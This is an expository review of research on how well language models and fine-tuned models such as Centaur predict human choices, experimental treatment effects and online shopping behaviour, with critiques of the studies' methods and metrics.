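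### Centaur, a model trained on experiments

If post-training makes models worse at predicting people because it rewards other things, training on human choices might make them better. Binz, Akata and colleagues tried this in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built a model called Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions or other text.

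Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 for people whose data it had not been trained on, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' models, each built for a particular kind of task. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 56% for Llama. It beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did well on some tasks that differed from those in its training data. It had been trained on a game about spaceships, and it predicted choices in a version about magic carpets better than Llama or a specialized model did. It also predicted people's responses to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although the researchers had deliberately left logical reasoning out of the training data. In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201 and found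 an average improvement of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the size of the loss from reasoning training. Post-training on human behavior can therefore make a model more human-like.

The main criticism is that Centaur may rely on patterns in people's past choices instead of understanding the task. Someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed the task but kept the choices, and Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialized models. When they removed the choice history in other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models.

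Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, examined the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one test they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to always press J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of keys, it still beat the specialized models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, though it did significantly better with the original ones.

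The test with the false order is weaker evidence than it may seem. The participants never received that order, and the rest of the text showed them pressing other keys, so a good predictor should learn to ignore it. Using past choices is also legitimate when they are available, but a researcher who wants to simulate a new experiment has no past choices from its participants to give the model.

Centaur has had mixed results when generating choices on its own. Binz and colleagues fed its own choices back to it in a slot-machine task, and it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8). But its training data included experiments with the same task. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a task outside its training data, in which players sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. A specialized model predicted people's choices better than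 Centaur did, and when Centaur played the task itself, it kept following old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests by Bowers and colleagues in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times also differed considerably from people's.

Other critics dispute that Centaur is a step toward a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behavior but does not explain how thinking works. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly argues that predicting behavior successfully is not the same as explaining it. This objection does not matter to someone who only needs to know what people will choose.

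Live Science asked Centaur's creators about Liu and Ding's findings and had received no response by publication. The 2026 result on new tasks partly addresses those findings, because it shows that Centaur learned more than the particular experiments in its training data. But Centaur was given each participant's earlier choices in the new tasks too, so the result doesn't settle how much it depends on them.

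### Simulated players as training data

Language models can also help predict choices by generating training data for a simpler model. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) did this with a game about hotels. In each of ten rounds, a computer-controlled travel agent shows the player one review of a hotel, and the player decides whether to go. The agent gains whenever the player goes, but the player gains only by going to good hotels and avoiding bad ones. Players therefore have to learn how far to trust the agent. The human players could enter lotteries or earn course credit for completing the game, so their reward did not depend directly on each choice.

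The researchers had several language models play the game thousands of times and trained small prediction models on the results. Qwen-2-72B produced the best training data. A predictor trained on about 4,100 of its simulated players correctly predicted 79.1% of real people's choices, more than when it was trained on 110 real people. A baseline predictor that used only how positive each review was, and ignored the agent's record, reached 76.6%. The simulated players were therefore useful partly because they reacted to earlier rounds as people do.

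Accuracy depended on which language model simulated the players, and predictors trained on data from Llama-3-8B reached only 71.9%. Predictors trained only on simulated players also gave less reliable probabilities than those trained on people. Data from real players still helped, since the most accurate and best calibrated predictor was trained on both kinds of data.

In this study, telling simulated players to act like an optimist, or like someone who cares about the room, reduced the number of players needed to reach a given accuracy. Persona prompting can therefore make a simulated group more varied and useful, even if it doesn't help predict what a particular person will do.

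### Agents that generalize to new games

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) addressed the harder problem of predicting choices in games nobody has played before. They began with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other also gets a bonus. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

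They wrote prompts that gave GPT-4o different depths of this reasoning, then found the mix of prompts that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people in an earlier experiment. They then tested the mix on variants of the game. This mattered because prompts with no basis in theory, such as those based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types, sometimes matched one version but failed on others. On four new games, the theory-based mix reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without special instructions.

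For the main test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 new games with different payoffs and rules. Some rewarded cooperation, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. They had built their simulated players months before designing these games. The simulated players assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without special instructions, 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited strategic reasoning did.

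This is some of the best evidence that a model can predict choices in new situations when asked. Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold on average for the whole set of 883,320. However, it covers only people's first attempt at a game, and Shapira and colleagues found post-trained models weakest in later rounds. Both authors have a financial interest in the company Expected Parrot, and Horton advises Anthropic.

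### From the laboratory to ordinary choices

A model that predicts laboratory choices well has captured something about how people weigh risks, respond to rewards and reason about one another. This should help it predict decisions with a similar structure, such as choosing between two insurance policies with clearly stated terms. There is less reason to expect this for most purchases, because an experiment lists all the options and payoffs in its instructions, while a shopper may overlook a product or misunderstand its price. Binz and colleagues could include only experiments that can be put into words, which excludes choices that depend on how something looks or feels.

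An experiment also removes many of the reasons people fail to act on their intentions. Participants can't forget or postpone the choice, because the experimenter presents it and waits for an answer. Someone who picks the larger, later reward in a laboratory may still never open a savings account. Predicting whether they will requires information about habits, reminders and available money that the laboratory record doesn't contain.

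Centaur's reliance on past choices could be less of a weakness outside the laboratory, because shops and video services often have a long record of what each customer did. Models trained on clicks already use such records directly. Researchers could test whether success in the laboratory extends to purchases by ranking several models on how well they predict people's laboratory choices, then checking whether the ranking stays the same when the models predict what those people buy.

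## Predicting how interventions change attitudes and actions

The error in a predicted treatment effect equals the error in the predicted average outcome with the intervention minus the error in the predicted average without it.

Suppose 40% of people support a carbon tax, and 44% do after reading a message in its favor, so the message raises support by 4 percentage points. A model that predicts 38% and 46% is off by only 2 points each time, about as close as the best synthetic polls come. But because its first prediction is too low and its second too high, it predicts an effect of 8 points, double the real one. A model that predicts 42% both times is also off by 2 points each time, and it predicts no effect. A third model, which predicts 60% and 64%, overestimates support by 20 points both times, so it predicts the level of support badly but gets the effect exactly right.

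Checking a model against ordinary survey data is therefore a poor test of how well it predicts effects, especially small ones. Researchers have to compare its predictions with experimental results.

### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in Nature in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 of these experiments, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants in nationally representative American samples. They predicted each effect by using persona prompting with GPT-4 and comparing the simulated answers across conditions.

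GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual effects. In an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85, meaning the predictions accounted for about 72% of the variation in the actual effects. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

Results from some of these experiments might have been in GPT-4's training data. To check whether this mattered, Hewitt and colleagues looked separately at unpublished studies and found a correlation of 0.90. In the Nature version, they repeated the check with studies that were not public before GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation remained high. Memorization of published results is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's success.

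The model was much worse at predicting how large the effects were. Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the paper that the predicted effects were about twice the real ones. A researcher who used these predictions to plan a study would recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

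Correlations were also lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions at once against the same outcome, such as twenty messages that all encourage vaccination. One likely reason is that the first collection mixed very different experiments, and telling a strong intervention on one topic from a weak one on another is easier than ranking twenty similar messages. The real differences between such messages may also be so small that chance affects their order. Experts' pooled forecasts were about as accurate as the model's. A company choosing between versions of a reminder faces the same kind of problem as a megastudy, so the correlation of 0.85 overstates how well a model would predict which versions work best.

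Bickley reports that combining a model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. He also found that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups, but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. Pew, however, found that digital twins made especially large errors for Republicans. This suggests that a model can predict a group's reactions well even when it predicts the group's opinions badly.

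The same ability could help someone choose harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to lower people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such content may still help a user find the most effective item in an existing set.

Models seem worse at predicting when an intervention will work, or for whom, than at predicting its average effect. Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, according to a summary in *The AI interviewer*. An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another, such as when a discount raises sales among new customers but not among regular ones. A company that wants to send the discount only to customers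 who will respond needs to predict the interaction.

### Beliefs and actions in 62 countries

Survey experiments mostly measure what people say after an intervention, which may not be what they go on to do. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) compared the two using an experiment on climate change with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of 11 interventions or to a control group. Some participants read that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are the main cause of warming. Others wrote a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years, or learned that more and more people in their country were concerned about the climate.

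The experiment measured three outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, both on scales from 0 to 100. They could also do online work to have up to eight trees planted. This last outcome is an incentivized choice because planting more trees took more effort.

Li and Ji gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku a profile of each participant and the text of any intervention the person had received. The profile included age, gender, country, education, household possessions, political views and the person's estimate of how many climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The models predicted the three outcomes in separate runs, and Li and Ji compared the models' errors with those of two standard regression methods that used similar facts about each person. The table shows the average error for the two regressions and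 for the three language models, with the number of trees converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Error on responses, regression | Error on responses, language models | Error on effects, regression | Error on effects, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Policy support | 14.0 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Trees planted | 40.6 | 42.0 | 7.1 | 13.1 |

Across all three outcomes, the language models' error was 1.07 times that of regression for individual responses, but 2.10 times that of regression for the interventions' effects. Checking only the individual responses would have made the models look nearly as good as regression.

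The meaning of this comparison depends on how Li and Ji trained the regressions, which they describe in two ways. In one description, they trained a separate regression on the people in each condition, so the regressions would have learned from real responses to every intervention. The language models did not have this advantage, and nobody has it when an intervention is new. In the other description, they fitted the regressions to participants from all conditions together, using demographic data. If those regressions did not account for the intervention, they would predict almost no effect for any intervention. That would be a worse result for the language models, because their error would be twice that of a forecaster who always predicts no change.

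Some of the error comes from chance in the human data. Dividing the participants among 62 countries and 12 conditions leaves about 80 people per group on average. If the standard deviation of the tree-planting scores is 40 points, the measured difference between two groups of 80 will be off by about 5 points on average by chance alone. Most of the regressions' error on this outcome could therefore be due to chance. But chance can't explain why the language models did worse, since Li and Ji compared both methods with the same human results.

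The language models made their largest errors on tree planting, but so did the regressions. Relative to regression, the language models did worst on belief, where their error on effects was about three times that of regression. Claude 3 Haiku's error was smaller for tree planting (8.4 points) than for belief (12.5). The raw errors therefore overstate the evidence that actions are especially hard for language models to predict.

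### Choosing a prompt by the wrong measure

Companies that simulate customers often adjust the prompt until the simulated answers resemble real ones. Li and Ji imitated this by testing several prompts on control-group participants, for whom they could measure the error on responses but not on effects. The prompt with the lowest error gave the model the answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. In the test, it lowered the error on responses from 23.8 points to 22.9.

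When Li and Ji used this prompt on the full experiment, the error in predicted effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, it rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. The prompt slightly improved the simulated answers but made the predicted effects, which matter to someone testing interventions, much less accurate.

Another prompt included an instruction to infer the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting a response. It barely changed the error on responses but lowered the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations, from about 9 points overall to between 5.4 and 5.8. This was close to the regressions' 4.3, even though the prompt contained no examples of other people's answers.

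Li and Ji found the same mismatch in two other experiments. In the first, on climate disinformation in 12 countries, the values prompt had the largest error in predicting responses (29.7 points, compared with 28.1 for the original prompt) but by far the smallest error in predicting effects (4.3, compared with 26.5). In the second, where people in 27 countries learned about the scientific consensus, the values prompt again had the largest error on responses and the smallest on effects, though the differences were small.

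Accuracy in predicting a country's responses was also a poor guide to accuracy in predicting effects there. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, the ten countries with the most accurately predicted responses and the ten with the most accurately predicted effects had three in common (Chile, China and Portugal). Two lists of ten picked at random from the 62 countries would share between one and two on average.

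### Do models derive actions from attitudes?

Li and Ji suggest that models predict actions partly by extending their predictions about attitudes. Among the participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11, so belief accounted for about 1% of the variation in planting. This is much weaker than the usual link between intention and behavior, as expected, since people can believe in climate change without intending to do this particular task. In GPT-4o-mini's predictions, the correlation between belief and planting was 0.39 with the original prompt, 0.49 with examples of similar people and 0.75 with the values prompt.

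Part of the increase from 0.11 to 0.39 could come from predicting from a short profile, whatever the method, rather than from a mistake about human nature. For example, if political orientation slightly affects both belief and tree planting, and the profile omits everything else that matters, such as patience or free time, the two outcomes will barely correlate among real people. But a method that predicts both from political orientation alone will give perfectly correlated predictions, even if each prediction is as accurate as the profile allows. A better test would compare the correlation in the language models' predictions with the correlation in the regressions' predictions.

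The figure of 0.75 has a simpler explanation. The values prompt is based on a theory in which values lead to beliefs, beliefs to a sense of obligation, and obligation to action, so a model that follows it will connect belief with action. But this prompt also produced the most accurate predictions of effects overall, so linking belief too closely to action can't be the main source of the errors. The prompt may have helped for another reason, such as leading the models to predict smaller effects.

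Li and Ji obtained more direct evidence by editing three of the interventions and running GPT-4o-mini again. They wrote three new versions of each. One only reworded the text, another removed its persuasive content, and the last argued the opposite. In the reversed message about scientists, for example, 99% of them agree that warming is mainly natural.

A model that understands persuasion should predict smaller effects for less persuasive messages, and GPT-4o-mini roughly did so for attitudes. Reversing the message about scientists reduced the model's overestimate of the effect by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 points for policy support. For tree planting, however, removing the persuasive content increased the error by 3.5 points, while reversing the message reduced it by 1.3. The model apparently responded to the message's content when predicting attitudes, but not consistently when predicting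 tree planting.

In a second set of edits, Li and Ji kept the interventions the same and changed what they told the model about attitudes and actions. If the errors came from linking attitudes and actions too closely, instructions that weakened the link should have reduced them.

| Instruction to the model | Scientific consensus | Growing public concern | Letter from one's future self |
|---|---|---|---|
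| Infer views and everyday behavior separately | +2.3 | +2.4 | +3.4 |
| Behavior often changes less, or more slowly, than views | −2.1 | −0.1 | +8.1 |

The numbers show the change in the error on tree planting, in points, so a minus sign means an improvement. The first instruction made all three predictions worse. The second improved the prediction for one intervention but worsened it for the letter, because the model had already underestimated the letter's effect on tree planting. The same instructions generally improved the predictions for belief and policy support.

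Li and Ji conclude that the link between attitudes and actions explains only part of the error, and that models fail to capture how a particular intervention leads people to act. This seems right, and it means a general warning about the gap between what people say and what they do is unlikely to fix a simulation. In the letter-writing interventions, for instance, participants imagined the future and wrote about it. The model received only a description of the exercise and had to predict how the experience would affect people.

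These results come from three small, old models, and the edits were tested on only one of them. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may make smaller errors. All three experiments also concerned the climate, a subject on which many people hold strong views that are easy to express. The link between attitudes and actions may be stronger in other areas, such as the choice between two brands of coffee, where a model that relies on attitudes would predict actions more accurately.

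### Published field experiments

A field experiment measures what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they donate, click on an advertisement or find a job. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 276 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. Chen, Hu and Lu used Claude 3 Opus to extract each experiment's setting and conclusions, which left 1,261 conclusions after manual checks. Claude then wrote two false versions of each conclusion. For example, if the real finding was that housing vouchers reduce employment, one false version was that they increase it and the other was that there is no relationship.

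GPT-4o received the setting and the three versions in random order and had to pick the true one. It was right 78% of the time when it reasoned first and 75% when it answered directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, was right 68% of the time when it reasoned first.

Random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time, is too low a baseline because the three kinds of answer are not equally likely to be true. Journals tend to publish experiments that found an effect, and interventions often work in the direction their designers hoped. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of the conclusions report an effect and 75% of those effects go in the expected direction. Someone who always picked the expected direction would then be right 67.5% of the time. Against that baseline, the model's advantage would be about 10 points instead of 45.

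GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the results. Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's accuracy on papers from different years. The training data ended in October 2023, and accuracy was highest on papers from 2024, which is evidence against simple memorization. But economists usually circulate their papers for years before journal publication, so the training data could have included earlier drafts with many of the 2024 results. The check on the survey experiments was stricter because it also excluded studies posted publicly before the training data ended.

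Chen and colleagues asked the model each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%, so asking again would not reveal most of the mistakes, as with synthetic surveys.

The models' mistakes are hard to anticipate. Chen and colleagues report that the models had difficulty with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, depending on whether the context was positive or negative. But for GPT-4o with reasoning, the best method they tested, the topic and tone of a conclusion together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy, and the overall relationship was not statistically significant.

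The test also covered only the direction of each effect. Chen and colleagues removed any numbers from the conclusions, so "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A government deciding whether to pay for job training would need to know the size of the increase. Still, the study suggests that a model, when asked, can often tell which way an intervention will change what people do, though part of its success may come from how predictable published findings are.

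### Training on past experiments

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on the results of earlier experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which simulations that prompted models without this training overestimated effects by two to ten times and predicted the wrong direction for 10% to 32% of statistically significant effects. To improve on this, the paper introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments on subjects such as politics, psychology and economics. Each record contains a participant's demographic profile, their experimental condition, the question and their answer.

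Kolluri and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on these records and tested them on experiments left out of the training data. Their main score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution of answers into the real one. For example, if everyone answers 6, predicting a 5 gives a smaller distance than predicting a 1. On a scale adjusted to run from 0 to 1, spreading the prediction evenly over all answers gives a distance of about 0.2. The lowest achievable distance is about 0.1 because of random variation in the human data.

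After fine-tuning, the small open Qwen model's predictions on unseen experiments were 36% closer to the human answers than the original model's, and 15% closer than those of GPT-4o, a much larger model. An earlier version of the paper gave 26% and 13%.

Predictions improved more, by 71%, when the model was trained on some of an experiment's conditions and tested on the rest. A company is in a similar position when it has tested eight messages and wants to predict the response to a ninth. But people usually give similar answers to the same question whichever message they have read, so a model could achieve much of this improvement by learning the typical answers to the question. It would then predict the average response to the ninth message well, even if it could not predict whether that message works better than the other eight.

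Kolluri and colleagues scored the distribution in each condition because every statistic that compares conditions depends on those distributions. Predicting the distributions perfectly would therefore also give the correct effects. But Li and Ji's results show that when predictions are imperfect, getting closer to the answers in each condition can make the predicted effects worse, so the improvements of 15% and 36% do not establish that fine-tuning improves predictions of effects. Testing this would require subtracting one condition's predicted average from another's and comparing the difference with the real effect. Like most of Chiron's training data, the experiments in SocSci210 record answers to questions.

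## Predicting purchases and market behavior

Online shops record what people search for, click on and buy, which allows a stricter test of language models than experiments that collect answers to questions. Models that are prompted without being trained on shopping records predict these actions poorly. Training on such records helps, although some of the reported gains are smaller when measured against a simple rule, such as always predicting that the shopper will leave.

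### Predicting a shopper's next action

Researchers usually test how well a model predicts shopping behavior by giving it the first part of a recorded visit to an online shop and having it predict what the shopper did next. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to share their data.

The model receives the text and structure of the current page, along with the earlier pages and what the shopper did on each. It has to predict whether the shopper will next click on something, type a search, or close the browser. A prediction counts as correct only if every detail matches. In one session, a shopper searched for "disney gift" and then for "disney gift card". Claude had predicted a click on a gift card, which counts as wrong even though the shopper may have wanted the same thing.

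DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models prompted without fine-tuning, predicted 11.9% of actions correctly. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned small open models on other sessions. They had Claude write a plausible reason for each recorded action, and trained the models to give a reason before predicting each action. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.3% to 17.3%.

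These figures are low partly because a web page can contain thousands of things to click on. Accuracy is much higher when people choose from a short list. *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection* (Ahmadi, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) asked 92 students how they would commute in five kinds of weather. The best prompted text-only model predicted 69.9% of their choices among five options, about the same as a standard machine-learning method trained on the students' answers (69.6%). The students' choices were hypothetical, whereas the Amazon sessions record real behavior.

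*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collected more information about each shopper. For four weeks, 51 frequent Amazon customers shopped as usual while a browser plug-in recorded their actions. The shoppers also described their personality and shopping habits, and the plug-in occasionally prompted them to explain why they had just done something. GPT-4.1, the best of four models asked to predict the shoppers' actions, got 21% to 22% right, with or without the personal descriptions and reasons. Most of its mistakes were clicks on the wrong part of the page.

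Training helped here too. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the OPeRA sessions, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many predictions and receives a reward for each exact match. The model's accuracy reached 39.6%.

### Buying or leaving

A shop cares most about whether a customer ends a session by clicking to buy or by leaving. Lu and colleagues scored predictions of this final action with F1, which combines the share of predicted purchases that happened with the share of actual purchases that the model predicted, and is high only if both shares are high.

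| Shopping records | Model | Next action (exact match) | Buy or leave (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, asked | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Lu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 17.3% | 33.9% |
| OPeRA | GPT-4.1, asked | 21.3% | 51.2% |
| OPeRA | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 35.1% | 75.9% |
| OPeRA | Customer-R1 | 39.6% | 79.5% |

The F1 scores for the two sets of records are not comparable. In the first set, 14% of sessions ended in a purchase, compared with about 60% in OPeRA, which recruited people who planned to buy something. The OPeRA scores also average the F1 for buying and the F1 for leaving.

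In the first set, a rule that always predicted a purchase would find every purchase and be right 14% of the time. If purchases were as common in the test sessions as in the full set, the rule's F1 would be about 24%, higher than the best prompted model's. The trained model did better than the rule.

Both datasets record real shopping, but the "purchases" are clicks on buttons such as "buy now" or "proceed to checkout", so some of those shoppers may not have paid.

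Models prompted to predict a shopper's next action too rarely predict that the shopper will give up. In the OPeRA test, 40 of the 902 actions were shoppers leaving. GPT-4.1 predicted leaving 29 times, DeepSeek-R1 five times, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never. Lu and colleagues found the same bias toward buying and suggest that it comes from training models to complete tasks. A shopping assistant fails its task if it closes the browser, even though a real shopper may do so after seeing nothing they liked.

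These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the bias may have weakened since. But *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), whose tests include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, describes a shopper who did not add a product to the cart, although most models predicted they would. It presents the case as typical. The same problem could affect simulated customers in sales conversations, which *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares with real purchases.

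Personal descriptions seem to help more once a model has been trained on behavior. Removing them from Customer-R1 lowered its accuracy at predicting the next action only from 39.6% to 37.8%, but lowered its F1 score for predicting whether a shopper would buy or leave from 79.5% to 59.7%. A trained model can learn which kinds of shoppers tend to buy, while a model that is only prompted has to infer how a personality trait affects shopping. But the data come from only about 50 people. If the same people appear in the training and test sessions, a description may also help by identifying the shopper, which would let the model repeat that person's habits.

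### A high score from predicting that people leave

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shop-R1*, report one of the largest gains from reinforcement learning. They trained a small Qwen model on 52,137 real shopping sessions and gave partial rewards for partly correct predictions, such as predicting a click but naming the wrong button. They gave larger rewards for predicting harder actions, so that the model would not learn to just predict that the shopper leaves. Accuracy rose from 16.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 27.7%.

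Most of this gain came from predicting departures. The model correctly predicted 81.8% of them, up from 49.8%, but only 7.4% of clicks and 7.5% of searches. The accuracies for the three actions imply that about 27% of the test actions were departures, so a rule that always predicted a departure would score about 27%, almost the same as Shop-R1. Zhang and colleagues point out that an even smaller version of the model reached the same 27.7% by predicting a departure nearly every time.

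The method improved predictions of clicks and searches from about 4% or 5% to about 7%, but the overall score is a poor measure of how well the model simulates shopping.

### Simulating a whole visit

In next-action tests, the model makes each prediction from what the real shopper has done so far, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. In a simulation, the model's own actions determine which page comes next, so small errors can add up. A simulated shopper with a 5% chance of making an unwarranted purchase on each of 13 pages would make at least one in about half of its visits.

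In *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) simulated complete shopping visits. They used 5,274 real sessions from a large East Asian shopping site and let simulated shoppers browse its pages. Real shoppers had a conversion rate (how often browsing leads to a purchase) of 13.5%. Two prompted systems, RecAgent and Agent4Rec, had rates of 64.3% and 31.0%.

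Other systems made far too few purchases. A prompted system based on OPeRA had a conversion rate of 1.6%, and the trained systems Shop-R1 and Customer-R1 had rates of 2.0% and 0.6%. The bias toward buying therefore depends on how researchers set up the simulation as well as on the model, and training on individual actions can reverse it.

Tang and colleagues built RecVerse, a system that simulates online shoppers. It views screenshots, keeps notes on what the shopper has seen and seems to want, and learns from complete visits. Its reward is higher when its numbers of clicks, cart additions and purchases match those in the real visit, and when it chooses products similar to the real shopper's. RecVerse's click rate was close to that of real shoppers (7.8% compared with 9.1%), but its conversion rate was too low, at 4.9%. A version that read text instead of screenshots had a more realistic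 conversion rate, 7.6%, but was worse at choosing the same products as the real shopper. Both versions used a model with 2 billion parameters, and doubling its size brought the conversion rate much closer to the real one.

Errors in the predicted conversion rate may cancel out when a shop compares two page designs. But Lu and colleagues consider simulated shoppers too unreliable for such comparisons, because small differences in the shoppers' behavior can reverse the result.

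### Filling a grocery basket

People buy many of the same groceries every week, so past purchases strongly predict future ones. *TwinStore* (2026) simulated supermarket customers with models that can process images and compared the results with real receipts the models had not seen. Repeat purchases made up 56% to 72% of a simulated trip and 73% of a real one.

The study also trained a classifier to tell simulated receipts from real ones. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it picks out the simulated receipt from a random pair of one simulated and one real, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.80 to 0.84 at first, which means the simulated receipts were fairly easy to spot. After the researchers calibrated the simulation, the receipts were hard to distinguish from real ones, and the score fell to 0.56 to 0.62. By comparison, the classifier scored 0.52 when it had to tell a household's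 earlier receipts from its later ones.

A language model can produce realistic shopping baskets without predicting a customer's purchases better than their past orders do. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) tested this with real orders from Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. The simulated shoppers predicted which aisles a customer's next order would come from better than a list of the most popular aisles did, but slightly worse than the customer's past orders did. A shop that only wants to predict the next order could therefore use its order records directly.

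The language model was more useful for choosing products that fit together in a single shopping trip. When it planned each trip around a purpose, a classifier was worse at telling the resulting baskets from real ones than it was with baskets drawn at random from the same purchase rates. Such baskets could help a shop study which products people buy together, but this result doesn't show whether the model can predict how people would respond to a new price.

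### Estimating willingness to pay

Shops often lack data on prices they have never charged, and *Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data* (2026) notes that testing prices on real customers can be slow or infeasible. Some researchers instead estimate willingness to pay from a language model's choices.

The researcher asks the language model to choose between many pairs of products that differ in features and price, then fits a statistical model called a logit to its choices. The logit assigns points to each feature and subtracts points for each dollar of the price. Two products with equal points each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the better product's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Willingness to pay for a feature is its points divided by the points lost per dollar. If breakfast adds 1 point and each dollar subtracts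 0.05, breakfast is worth $20.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 240 pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The table compares the results, in Hong Kong dollars per night, with estimates from a 2015 study of hotel guests.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
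| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Alcohol in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

Gemini, the newest of the three models, came closest to people on everything except the view. All three undervalued the view and overvalued the club and free cancellation. However, each model had instructions to choose on behalf of a user it had no information about, not to predict what hotel guests would choose. The differences therefore don't show how well the models would predict people's choices.

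The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Removing the prompt's explanation that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails cut Llama's value for the club from 1,874 to 864. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a business traveler whose company was paying, Gemini's value rose to 92,562, although no room in the test cost more than 3,200. Price probably hardly affected Gemini's choices any more, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time.

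The human figures come from hypothetical choices, not bookings, so hypothetical bias may have inflated them. A hotel could test the estimates by checking how many guests pay extra for the harbor view at different prices.

### How many packs people buy

Demand also depends on how much each customer buys. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with 52 young South Koreans who had answered an unpublished 2010 survey about instant noodles. This human benchmark was also hypothetical, because respondents imagined shopping for a week's groceries. They saw three brands, one of which had a special offer, such as a coupon or a free gift. For each of 12 combinations of brand and offer, they said whether they would buy noodles, which brand they would choose and how many packs they would take.

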